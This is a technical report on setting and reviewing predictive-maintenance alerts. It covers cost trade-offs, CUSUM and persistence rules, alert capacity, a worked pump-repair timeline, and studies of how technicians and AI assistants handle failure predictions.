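The number of usable warnings is uncertain too. At the original prices, with false alarms at 1,000 each, the model breaks even with two usable warnings a year. The 95% confidence interval for its usable recall starts at 26%, or 2.6 warnings in ten failures, so the model would probably still pay for itself. At 2,000 per false alarm, it would need four warnings, and the team could be much less sure of breaking even because four is above the low end of that interval.

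The same test shows how much the Scania results depend on the cost of an unnecessary check. In this table, the costs of 7 to 10 for class 0 trucks are all multiplied by the same factor, while the predictions of Dimidov and colleagues' model stay the same. The resulting costs are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Price of unnecessary checks | Dimidov and colleagues' model | Every truck in class 4 | Never alert |
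|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Scania's | 14,500 | 12,900 | 56,100 |
| Half | 22,300 | 25,200 | 56,100 |
| Scania's own | 37,700 | 49,700 | 56,100 |
| One and a half times | 53,200 | 74,200 | 56,100 |
| Double | 68,700 | 98,700 | 56,100 |

The model is the cheapest of the three options as long as checks cost between about 0.34 and 1.6 times Scania's figures. The ranking of the two simple strategies is much more sensitive to costs. If calling a class 0 truck "class 4" cost 12 instead of 10, never alerting would be cheaper than putting every truck in class 4. A fleet with more expensive workshop visits would also want to change the alert threshold, which could keep the model worthwhile at higher prices.

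When only the ratio between two costs matters, a formula can show where the preferred model changes. Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, published one for vibration readings divided into short windows:

Cost per faulty window = κ × R × (1 − P) / P + (1 − R)

P is precision, R is recall, and κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of missing a faulty window. The first term counts the false alarms for each faulty window, and the second counts the misses.

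Wang and colleagues' model had a precision of almost 100% and a recall of 71%. The strongest alternative had a precision of 92% and a recall of 74%, so the two F1 scores were nearly the same. Under the formula, however, their model is cheaper when κ is above 0.52. The break-even point against another alternative is 0.34.

The cost comparison leaves out the option of raising an alarm on every window. About two thirds of the test windows were faulty, so constant alarms would cost about 0.5 × κ, less than any of these models when κ is below roughly 0.58. Above that value, Wang and colleagues' model is the cheapest choice, so neither alternative to that model is ever the cheapest on this test.

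Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as illustrative. Each window lasts a twentieth of a second, and the test data come from 32 seconds of one bearing's vibration. A maintenance team pays for inspections and breakdowns, so it should use alerts and failures in the formula instead of windows, and count a failure as detected only if the warning was usable.

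## Choose the threshold that triggers an alert

If a false alarm costs 3,000, the pump model only breaks even. The plant can improve on that without a new model by changing the rule that turns a score into an alert. A higher threshold, or a rule that waits for a second high score, reduces false alarms but delays some correct alerts and prevents others.

### Why false alarms outnumber correct alerts

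The pump model raises a false alarm on 1% of scores from healthy pumps. The fleet produces about 10,310 of these scores a year, which leads to about 103 false alarms. That is more than the total number of scores from pumps with a failing bearing, which is 90 a year.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

Precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

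Here p is the base rate, the share of scores that come from failing machines. TPR is the share of those scores that the model flags, and FPR is the share it flags among scores from healthy machines. For the pumps, p is 0.87%, TPR is 33% and FPR is 1%.

| Pump model | Correct flags a year | False flags a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 30 | 104 | 22% |
| Flags every faulty score | 90 | 104 | 46% |
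| Flags a tenth as many healthy scores | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Same model, but bearings fail a tenth as often | 3 | 105 | 3% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate raises precision more than catching every faulty score does. The last row shows that the same model is far less precise where failures are rarer, so its precision at another plant can mislead a buyer. These figures count single scores, and precision after merging is only 7%.

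A false-alarm rate also means little without the number of tests. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.08% on a benchmark wind farm with seven turbines. That rate would give eight false alarms a year on the pumps' weekly scores, but 69 a day on a single sensor tested every second. The rate was low because the study set a cautious threshold and applied the highest of the seven turbines' values to all of them. The detector missed three of the nine faults.

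The 2026 design study *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* covers an extreme case with 100,000 channels tested every second. Limiting false alerts caused by chance to one every ten days would require setting each threshold about 6.8 standard deviations from normal. A slowly developing fault could stay below that threshold for a long time.

### What the CUSUM test gives up for fewer false alarms

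A threshold on single readings ignores everything that came before. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. For a reading x that normally averages μ with standard deviation σ, the sum S changes like this:

New S = max(0, old S + (x − μ)/σ − k)

The test raises an alert when the sum S passes a limit h. Subtracting k pulls S back towards zero while the machine is healthy. Teams usually set k to half the shift they want to catch, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

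*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with a normal average of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The true average rises to about 56.5 after the seventh reading.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above normal | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
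| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM raises its alert on reading 12, the fifth after the change. No reading comes near 65, the usual limit of three standard deviations, so a threshold on single readings would not have triggered an alert.

On average, this CUSUM gives a false alarm every 465 readings and takes 10.4 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation. The three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm every 370 readings and takes 44 to catch the same shift. The limit catches a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster, in 2.0 readings rather than 2.6, so engineers often run both.

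Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for both. With k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, it simplifies to:

Readings to a false alarm ≈ 2 × (eᵇ − b − 1)

Readings to detection ≈ 2 × (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

where b = h + 1.166. As b goes up, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially while the detection time grows in a straight line. In other words, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time to a false alarm. If the pump plant ran a CUSUM on each of its 200 pumps with weekly readings, it would get:

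| h | Average readings to a false alarm, per pump | Average readings to detection | False alarms a year, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 100 | 6.1 | 104 |
| 5.07 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 7.35 | 10,000 | 15.0 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays detection by about four and a half weeks, because it takes about four and a half more readings and readings are weekly. With a delay of 10.5 weeks, the average detection would come after the bearing had failed, because the P-F interval is nine weeks.

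Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the general rule for when false alarms are rare:

Delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / D

D measures how different faulty readings are from healthy ones. For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. No other test with the same time to a false alarm has a shorter average delay in the worst case than the CUSUM. The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the team knows their distribution before and after the change.

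More frequent readings speed up detection. With daily readings and h at about 7, the fleet would still have ten false alarms a year, but detection would take about 14 days. This estimate is optimistic because each day's vibration resembles the previous day's. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to run for 200 readings between false alarms runs for only 38 when the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply the test to the prediction errors.

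The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the fault started, which is the first reading after S was last at zero. This estimate can be far off. In the textbook example it is reading 2, which is six readings too early.

### How persistence rules work

Most plants use a simpler rule than a CUSUM. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) analyses the "delay-timer" used in the process industries, a persistence rule that triggers an alert only after n readings in a row pass the threshold.

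Requiring n consecutive readings over the threshold can add more than n − 1 readings to the detection delay. If readings are independent, as Adnan and colleagues assume, and a faulty machine exceeds the threshold nine times in ten, waiting for two in a row takes 2.3 readings on average instead of 1.1. If the faulty machine exceeds it only half the time, the wait averages six readings instead of two. A rule such as "three of the last five" doesn't require consecutive readings, so it is better suited to a fault that shows up intermittently.

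In hospital monitoring, a short delay before an alert can prevent many false alarms when most of them are brief. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50%, and trauma-unit records in which a five-second delay would have cut alarms by 49%. An industrial false alarm caused by a week of unusual load would outlast a 14-second delay, so the delay has to be longer than whatever usually causes the false alarms.

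The threshold and the wait before an alert also affect each other, so *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms in business processes, tunes them together. A team that adds a persistence rule to an already strict threshold loses more warning time to guard against the same false alarms.

### Two flags in a row on the pumps

The pump plant considers raising an alert only when a pump's score passes the threshold two weeks in a row. If false flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 1% a week, the whole fleet would produce about one false alert a year under this rule. In practice, an unusual load or a drifting sensor often lasts into the following week, so suppose that about one false flag in ten repeats. If the model flags a failing bearing every week after the first flag, the rule delays every correct alert by seven days.

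| | One flag | Two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times | 45, 38, 33, 30, 26, 21, 12 and 5 days | 38, 31, 26, 23, 19, 14 and 5 days |
| Usable warnings | 6 | 5 |
| Late warnings | 2 | 2 |
| Missed failures | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | About 104 | About 10 |
| Precision | 7% | 41% |

The 21-day warning drops to 14 days, which is too short for a planned repair. The pump that gave five days' warning fails before its second flag. At 52,000 saved per usable warning, the yearly results are:

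| Cost of one false alarm | One flag | Two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 260,000 | 255,000 |
| 1,000 | 208,000 | 250,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 230,000 |
| 4,000 | −104,000 | 220,000 |

The stricter rule gives up 52,000 but avoids 94 false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a false alarm costs less than about 550. Including the value of a controlled stop doesn't change the choice, because each rule gives two late warnings of at least five days. Keeping a spare bearing in stock doesn't change it either, because both rules then gain one usable warning.

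A team considering a lower threshold should check whether the additional alerts, taken alone, meet the break-even precision from the cost calculation. At 1,000 per false alarm, break-even is 1.9%. The one-flag rule as a whole is well above that, with six usable warnings in 112 alerts, or 5.4%. But the 95 alerts it adds to those from the stricter rule include just one usable warning, or 1.1%, so they lose money even though the rule as a whole makes a profit.

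The comparison depends on a single pump with 21 days' warning. If the stricter rule lost two usable warnings in another year, instead of one, the break-even cost of a false alarm would double to about 1,100.

### Strict and loose thresholds on real wind turbines

In their August 2026 preprint *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang tested thresholds on the turbine data behind the CARE score. They chose their method using data from 23 turbines, then tested it on 13 others, which had 18 periods with a developing fault and 19 normal ones.

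Their detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many related readings in a few numbers. It scores each new set of readings by the error in reconstructing them from that summary. For each turbine, they fitted the model on one stretch of healthy data and set the threshold on a later healthy stretch, so that only 0.5% of the scores there exceeded it. They counted a turbine as flagged when the benchmark's counter reached its usual limit.

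| Detector and threshold | Faults caught, of 18 | False-positive events, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, threshold set on later healthy data | 5 | 4 |
| PCA, threshold set on the training data | 13 | 12 |
| Isolation forest, fixed setting | 13 | 17 |
| Isolation forest, tuned on the first 23 turbines | 12 | 9 |

The fixed isolation forest caught the most faults only because it raised alarms in most periods, including 72% of the faulty ones and 89% of the normal ones. The strict PCA detector wasn't much better at telling them apart, raising alarms in 28% of faulty periods and 21% of normal ones. Moving a threshold changes how many alerts a model raises, but no threshold will separate faulty machines from healthy ones if their scores overlap this much.

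The tuned isolation forest caught seven more faults than the strict detector and raised five more false alarms. That favorable ratio depends on the test's mix of periods, about half of which were faulty. If a wind farm had 50 normal periods for every faulty one, the tuned forest would raise about 34 extra false alarms for each extra fault it caught. An owner might still accept that for a gearbox, but probably not for a part that is cheap to replace.

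The strict detector's results also varied by site, which an owner wouldn't see from the combined result alone. At one of the three wind farms, it raised no false alarms but caught none of the five faults. At another, it caught four of 11 faults and accounted for all four false-positive events.

Liu and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show that the detector is better than fairly tuned alternatives, or that it would be sensitive at any wind farm. A version based on physical relationships, such as how temperature should follow power, caught none of the 18 faults. The researchers also warn against treating the time of the first alert as an estimate of remaining life. They don't promise that 0.5% of future healthy readings will cross the threshold, because neighbouring readings are related and conditions change.

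### What persistence and merging did in a GPU cluster

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, a September 2026 study of graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tested the alert rule separately from the model. The system raises an alert when at least N of the latest K scores pass the threshold, then blocks repeat alerts during a cooldown period. The researchers chose the threshold, N, K and the cooldown together for each type of fault.

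The full system gave median lead times of 17 to 36 hours for the failures it caught. The table shows the effect of removing the persistence rule or the cooldown. Its counts are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Fault type (failures in test) | Full rule | Without persistence | Without cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory remapping failure (26) | 11 caught, 7 false, 22 hours | 18 caught, 44 false, 21 hours | 5 caught, 5 false, 20 hours |
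| Unknown power error (10) | 7 caught, 25 false, 36 hours | 4 caught, 16 false, 12 hours | 1 caught, 0 false, 5 hours |
| High temperature (15) | 12 caught, 7 false, 23 hours | 8 caught, 6 false, 9 hours | 3 caught, 18 false, 10 hours |
| Uncorrected memory errors (6) | 2 caught, 1 false, 17 hours | 2 caught, 8 false, 14 hours | 2 caught, 6 false, 5 hours |

For remapping failures, removing persistence increased detections, as expected, but also caused many more false alarms. For power and temperature faults, removing it reduced detections and cut the median warning time by more than half. Waiting for more readings can't by itself make an alert earlier. Persistence probably filtered out brief spikes, which allowed a lower threshold that caught faults sooner. With only 6 to 26 failures of each type, though, one or two failures could change any of these comparisons.

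In live use, ByteDance chose a much stricter threshold because each alert means moving work to other machines and running diagnostics. The company picked the threshold with the highest precision that still met a minimum recall. In one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, the system raised 50 alerts for remapping failures, and engineers confirmed 40. ByteDance keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed.

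### Cap alerts at what the crew can investigate

The cheapest rule on paper is no use if it produces more alerts than people can check. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, compare hospital alert models under two limits:

Correct alerts + false alarms ≤ capacity

Correct alerts / all alerts ≥ minimum precision

They first discard every setting that breaks either limit, then compare the rest by cost. For the second limit, they cite a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea, in which the median doctor wanted a precision of at least 28.5%. If the pump team required the same precision, a rule with eight correct alerts could have at most 20 false alarms a year. The two-flag rule meets this requirement, but the one-flag rule falls far short of it.

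Suppose the pump plant can investigate two alerts a week, or 104 a year. The one-flag rule produces 112 a year, slightly more than the plant can investigate. If they arrived at random, three or four weeks a year would bring at least five alerts. The two-flag rule produces about 17 alerts a year.

One way to limit the number of alerts is to alert on a fixed share of scores. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) uses the top 1%, so that every model in its comparison produces a similar number of alerts. That is fair for a comparison, but a plant that used the top 1% each week would investigate two pumps even when the whole fleet was healthy, and still only two when five bearings were failing. It is safer to find the threshold that gave a manageable number of alerts in the past and keep it fixed.

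A hard cap on the number of alerts can also discard important ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of software that detects computer intrusions, replayed past alerts with a limit of ten. Earlier alerts filled the queue and kept out both alerts about a real attack, which a higher limit recovered. If a maintenance team needs a cap, it should rank open alerts by urgency and let a more urgent new alert replace a less urgent old one.

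### Choose the rule step by step

1. Write down the required lead time, the saving from a usable warning and a low and high cost for a false alarm.
2. List candidate rules. Each one combines a threshold, a persistence rule and a way of merging repeated alerts.
3. Run every candidate on data from after the model's training period. Count usable warnings, false alarms and total alerts a week, separately for each site or type of machine.
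4. Drop the candidates that produce more alerts than the crew can investigate.
5. Choose the cheapest of the rest, and check that it stays the cheapest, or close to it, across the range of false-alarm costs.
6. Test the chosen rule once on a later period that played no part in the choice.

Step 3 matters because a model fits its training data better than it fits new data. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* chose the thresholds with the lowest total cost, as in step 5, but calculated that cost on the training data. In the wind-turbine test, the threshold chosen on training data produced three times as many false-positive events as the one chosen on later data.

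The later period also has to be long enough. Ten weeks of pump data would contain about 20 false alarms under the one-flag rule but only two under the two-flag rule. Two are too few to tell whether the rate is ten a year or 20. Ten weeks would also contain only about two failures. A year of data is a more realistic minimum for this fleet, but the number of usable warnings would still be uncertain.

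### Separate "watch" and "act" levels

A single threshold has to both catch faults early and justify an expensive response. With two thresholds, a weak signal triggers a cheap check and only a stronger one triggers a work order. The orbital data centre study proposes more levels, with fixed limits on single readings to protect against immediate danger, persistence and rate-of-change rules to protect components, and comparisons across many readings and machines to help with diagnosis and longer forecasts.

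A single flag could put a pump on watch. The sensors are already in place, so the software can score that pump again after three days instead of seven at almost no cost. If the score is still high, the pump moves to the "act" level and an engineer starts the diagnosis.

| Rule for an "act" alert | Lead times | Usable warnings |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 45, 38, 33, 30, 26, 21, 12 and 5 days | 6 |
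| Flagged again after seven days | 38, 31, 26, 23, 19, 14 and 5 days | 5 |
| Flagged again after three days | 42, 35, 30, 27, 23, 18, 9 and 2 days | 6 |

Checking after three days keeps all six usable warnings, though one of them has no time to spare. The shorter wait will probably let through more false alarms. If a false alarm costs 1,000, the three-day rule is still the better choice unless it adds more than 52 of them a year.

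The watch level saves money only if the response to it stays cheap. If a technician visited every pump on watch, at 1,000 a visit, the 104 false flags would cost 104,000 a year, twice the value of the extra usable warning. But the plant can move a pump with a very high score straight to the "act" level, because a fast-developing fault may not leave three days for a second look.

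## Review an alert and choose a response before time runs out

Even under the pump plant's two-flag rule, ten of the 17 alerts a year are false, so someone has to check each one before the plant spends money on a repair. Because the check uses up days that the repair may need, the reviewer should work out early how long the check can take.

### How to review an alert

1. Set a provisional deadline. Until there is evidence about this particular machine, use the lead times of past correct alerts for the same kind of fault.
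2. Check the sensor. A loose cable or a gap in the data can produce a high score. Compare the reading with a second sensor on the same machine, or ask a technician to take one by hand.
3. Compare the machine with similar ones, and look up recent work on it. If every pump on a line changed on the same day, a change in load is more likely than a worn bearing. If only one changed, and fitters worked on it last week, they may have caused the change.
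4. Look for a second kind of evidence. Another reading from the same sensor can repeat the same error, so a suspected bearing fault calls for something different, such as an oil sample. A normal temperature doesn't rule out a bearing fault, because heat is a late sign.
5. Estimate the time left as a range, and plan with the early end of it.
6. Set the latest decision date, and name the person who will decide.

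The last step is a subtraction:

Latest decision date = cautious failure date − time from the decision to the finished work

For a planned bearing repair, review and diagnosis take the first 5 of the 18 days, leaving 13 after the decision. The team should also agree on what happens if nobody has decided by the decision date. Otherwise the pump keeps running, which is the most dangerous outcome if the fault is real.

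The decision is usually a choice among six responses, some of which work well together.

| Response | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The evidence points to a sensor, the load or recent work | A recorded reason, and a repair if the sensor is faulty |
| Watch | The evidence is weak and there is time for another reading | A date for that reading, and a level that would trigger action |
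| Inspect | A measurement could change the decision | A result before the latest decision date |
| Reduce the load | The fault is plausible and a lower load would slow it | Continued measurements, in case it doesn't |
| Plan a repair | The fault is likely and there is time to finish | A part, a production slot and a condition for stopping early |
| Stop now | A failure could injure someone, or could come before any repair | A standby machine, or acceptance of the lost production |

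### One alert, from arrival to repair

The model scores the pump fleet on Sunday evenings. On Sunday 1 March, one pump's score is high enough to go straight to the "act" level. Last year's eight correct alerts gave between 5 and 45 days' warning, and six gave at least 21. The reliability engineer takes 21 days as a cautious estimate and works backwards from a failure on Sunday 22 March.

| Step | Days needed | Latest start |
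|---|---|---|
| Review the alert | 2 | Wednesday 4 March |
| Diagnose the fault and write the work order | 3 | Friday 6 March |
| Order the bearing | 7 | Monday 9 March |
| Request a production slot | 5 | Monday 16 March |
| Start the repair | 1 | Saturday 21 March |

Monday 9 March is the last day to decide on the planned repair, because someone has to order the bearing then. Two of last year's eight pumps failed in less than 21 days, so the engineer also plans to stop the pump early if the bearing temperature reaches 5 °C above normal.

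On Monday 2 March, the analyst finds that readings from both vibration sensors on the pump have risen, which makes a sensor fault unlikely. The pump beside it does the same work, and its readings haven't changed. But the analyst sees in the maintenance log that fitters realigned the motor in February, and poor alignment also causes vibration.

On Wednesday 4 March, a technician measures the vibration at each frequency. Poor alignment usually causes peaks at the shaft's rotation speed and at twice that speed, while a damaged bearing causes peaks at frequencies that depend on its dimensions. The technician finds small peaks at one of the bearing's frequencies, and the temperature is normal.

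On Friday 6 March, three days before the deadline, the engineer orders the bearing. The operations manager lowers the load. The planner intends to request a slot when the bearing arrives on 13 March, so the work would finish on Thursday 19 March.

A second measurement on Tuesday 10 March shows that the peaks have doubled in six days. The engineer moves the cautious failure date forward to Wednesday 18 March, so the existing plan would finish a day late. On Tuesday, the planner requests an earlier slot. Production can spare the pump on Sunday 15 March, and the fitters finish on Monday 16 March. They find pits in the old bearing. The analyst records the alert as correct but leaves the lead time blank, because nobody can know when the bearing would have failed.

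### When more evidence is worth the wait

Another measurement is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the engineer estimates a 40% chance of a real fault. Replacing a healthy bearing would waste 8,000, and replacing a failing one in time would save 52,000, so repairing is much better on average than doing nothing. A measurement that costs 1,000 and shows for certain whether the bearing is failing could still be worth taking first, because it has a 60% chance of preventing a needless repair. However, waiting for the result could make a necessary repair too late.

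Value of waiting = (1 − q) × cost of a needless repair − cost of the measurement − q × h × saving from a timely repair

Here q is the chance that the fault is real, and h is the chance that waiting turns a usable warning into a late one. Last year's eight correct alerts give a rough estimate of h.

| Extra wait | Usable warnings lost, of 8 alerts | Value of waiting if q is 40% | Value of waiting if q is 80% |
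|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 3,800 | 600 |
| 7 days | 1 | 1,200 | −4,600 |
| 14 days | 3 | −4,000 | −15,000 |

An engineer who is already fairly sure should therefore wait a few days at most. The figures are rough because they come from eight alerts and assume the measurement is always right. A measurement that sometimes missed a failing bearing would be less useful.

When the part is cheap, the team can often avoid the choice by ordering it immediately and continuing to measure until it arrives, as the engineer did on 6 March.

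### What truck technicians did with breakdown predictions

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) also examines the choice between repairing and waiting, and is the most detailed study in this report of how skilled people use failure alerts. Harris and Yellen followed engine repairs at the private truck fleet of an American consumer-goods company. Each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, and a truck can produce 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes in a day, most of them unimportant.

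In March 2020 the company bought a prediction tool, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It raises alerts of high or medium severity, using only readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see. The study compares the six months before the purchase with a 20-month period that started a year after the purchase. The data cover about 700 trucks and include 1.3 billion sensor readings, 8.3 million fault codes, nearly 3,000 alerts and the company's repair records. The study doesn't count scheduled maintenance as a repair, because the technicians had no choice about it.

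High-severity alerts appeared in 21.4% of the weeks in which a truck broke down and in 2.3% of the other weeks. Because breakdowns occurred in under 2% of truck-weeks, about six in seven of these alerts came in a week without one. In some of those weeks, a repair may have prevented a breakdown.

Technicians responded to the alerts but often decided against a repair. To separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the readings behind it, Harris and Yellen looked at the period before the company had the tool and worked out in which weeks it would have raised an alert. In those weeks, technicians were already 8 percentage points more likely than usual to repair the truck. Once they could see the alerts, the increase was 26 points, so the alert itself added 18. Even then, they repaired the truck in only 37% of the weeks with a high-severity alert.

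The fleet's repair and breakdown rates showed no statistically significant change after the tool was introduced. Technicians made repairs in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool and 10.5% after, while breakdowns went from 1.4% to 1.7%. Harris and Yellen suspect that the pandemic hid the tool's benefit by making parts scarce and repairs more expensive, so they built a model of the technicians' decisions to separate the tool's effect from the pandemic's.

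In the model, a technician decides each week whether to repair a truck or wait, and repairs it if they think the risk of a breakdown is above a threshold. The threshold depends mainly on the ratio of the repair cost to the breakdown cost. It also depends on what the technician expects to happen later, since one who expects parts to run out has a reason to repair sooner. The model uses thousands of these choices to estimate how risky the technicians thought each truck was. Harris and Yellen then compared these estimates with the actual breakdowns.

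The technicians' judgement improved from 0.598 to 0.704 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing. A machine-learning model trained on all the available data reached 0.779. Harris and Yellen then simulated 500,000 truck-years with and without the tool, keeping repair costs at their earlier level. The tool reduced wrong decisions, meaning those a technician who knew the true risk would not have made, from 4.3% of truck-weeks to 1.5%.

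In the simulation, the tool saved $240 per truck per year, or 85% of the saving possible with perfect knowledge of the risk. All of the saving came from avoiding unnecessary repairs, which cut repair costs by about $300, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. The tool's main value was apparently that technicians could leave a truck alone when they saw no alert, although the company had bought it to find trucks at risk of breaking down.

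The saving is often given as $240 to $480. The lower figure assumes a breakdown costs $5,000 and the higher one assumes $10,000, so the range doesn't show the statistical uncertainty. The study also had no comparison fleet without the tool. If the model wrongly attributes some of the pandemic's effects to the technicians' judgement, the estimated saving is wrong too. The evidence that technicians changed their repairs in response to alerts is stronger than the evidence that the company saved money.

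The estimate changed slightly between versions. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, Harris reported that the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs. Harris (2025) still lists the study as a working paper in a July CV.

### Let reviewers correct the model

A reviewer who rejects an alert usually knows why, and that reason can improve later alerts. Nikitin and Kaski (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, built this into a system that predicts problems on office computers and servers. When maintenance experts found a wrong prediction, they explained in ordinary language how they would have judged the machine. The researchers turned each explanation into a rule, such as one that gives a high risk to a computer with several kinds of warning at once. The final score is a weighted average:

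Score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × score from the experts' rules

The system gives a rule more weight on computers that resemble the one it came from. Experts receive a daily list of computers, riskiest first, and can see which rules apply to each. They choose how many predictions to review.

Adding 20 rules raised recall from 69% to 77% and lowered precision from 87% to 84% on three weeks of past data from 1,075 computers. "Failure" here means an unusually large number of errors and warnings in the next five days, which is easier to predict than a breakdown.

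In the small live test, experts checked between three and 26 predictions a day over eight or nine days (the paper gives both durations). Most of the predictions led them to a problem worth a repair ticket, and some matched complaints from users. The checks took about four hours of work a week. Nikitin and Kaski say the system could eventually cut users' requests for help by up to 50%. They projected this from finding more than three problems a day at a company with about six requests a day, and didn't measure a fall in requests. The live test also didn't compare the model with and without the experts' rules, so the evidence for the rules comes only from past data.

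*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for repair recommendations. The engineer makes the final decision, and any corrections are used to retrain the model. A plant that does this should first confirm each correction, ideally by inspecting the part, so that the model isn't trained on the reviewer's mistakes.

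### Do explanations improve decisions?

Software can show which readings raised a score. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) argues that predictions won't make maintenance more efficient if technicians distrust them, and that experts find it hard to act on a prediction they don't understand. This is plausible, but greater trust helps only when the prediction is right.

The best experimental support comes from quality inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked Siemens factory workers to each check 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had found a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays. They measured balanced accuracy,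 which is the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and the accuracy on healthy ones.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers' balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions that factory workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | Not applicable |
| Radiologists' balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Wrong AI predictions that radiologists overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | Not applicable |

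The heatmap helped both groups overall and didn't slow them down. However, the radiologists who saw it overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, so an explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

The benefit at Siemens may not carry over to maintenance, because a factory worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing, while a maintenance reviewer can't see inside a running bearing. A chart showing that vibration raised the score explains the alert, but the reviewer still needs a measurement to find out whether the bearing is worn. In one experiment with a decision aid for maintenance, showing people more of its reasoning had no significant effect on their trust, workload or reliance on it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports conflicting results from user studies in other fields, including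 one where longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

Idaho National Laboratory has asked nuclear-plant staff what they want to see. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (2024), Walker, Lin and colleagues tested VIPER, software that diagnoses faults in the pumps that supply a plant's cooling water. It shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence, the readings that most affected the result, and how current values compare with past ones. Another screen links trends to the plant's operating log, because a large change may only mean that someone switched off a pump.

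At a staff event, 17 of 22 people said the screen showed nothing unnecessary. When asked what was missing, three wanted the normal range beside each reading and two wanted an estimate of the time to failure, which VIPER didn't give. A few people preferred a simple overview with details underneath. In a separate test with seven people, most found the check boxes confusing.

These are preferences, and most came after a two- to five-minute demonstration. Walker and colleagues proposed an experiment to compare decisions made with and without the model's diagnosis, but hadn't run it. Until someone runs it, a sensible screen for the pump team would show the readings behind the alert against their normal range, the same readings from similar pumps, recent maintenance work, the share of similar alerts that proved correct, and the last date for a decision.

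### What language-model assistants can do

Much of reviewing an alert is looking up information, a task that suits large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) presents CodeReAct, a system that answers questions about work orders by writing and running code. An analyst could ask such a system which pumps had a bearing replaced in the past year.

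Other systems help diagnose the fault. In Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues' *Agentic4PDM* (2026), several language-model agents compare a machine's signal with labelled examples of each possible fault, work out which faults they can't yet tell apart and propose further measurements. One agent then suggests a diagnosis, while a separate controller checks that the agents followed the procedure and keeps a record. The system had a higher macro F1 than the comparison methods on bearing and motor data and on a customer's industrial test set. A plant would also need to know whether the extra measurements leave enough time for the repair.

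Choosing what to do about a fault is a different task, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark for it. A model receives a rule that has detected an abnormal condition on a known machine, such as a wind turbine or a chiller, and must recommend the right inspection or repair. The benchmark exists because this step still depends on a few people with experience of the particular equipment.

A language model can write fluent answers that contain basic mistakes. Walker and colleagues asked a model to describe a VIPER screen on which "DT" stood for differential temperature. The model expanded it to "decision tree" in one answer and "digital thermometer" in another. It also misread the peak of a graph and described a panel that didn't exist. VIPER colours each sentence according to how well reference documents support it, but this automatic check agreed with human judges only about 70% of the time.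 The language models in that test are now old, and current ones are much more capable. A plant should still test an assistant on the plant's own abbreviations and past faults before relying on it.

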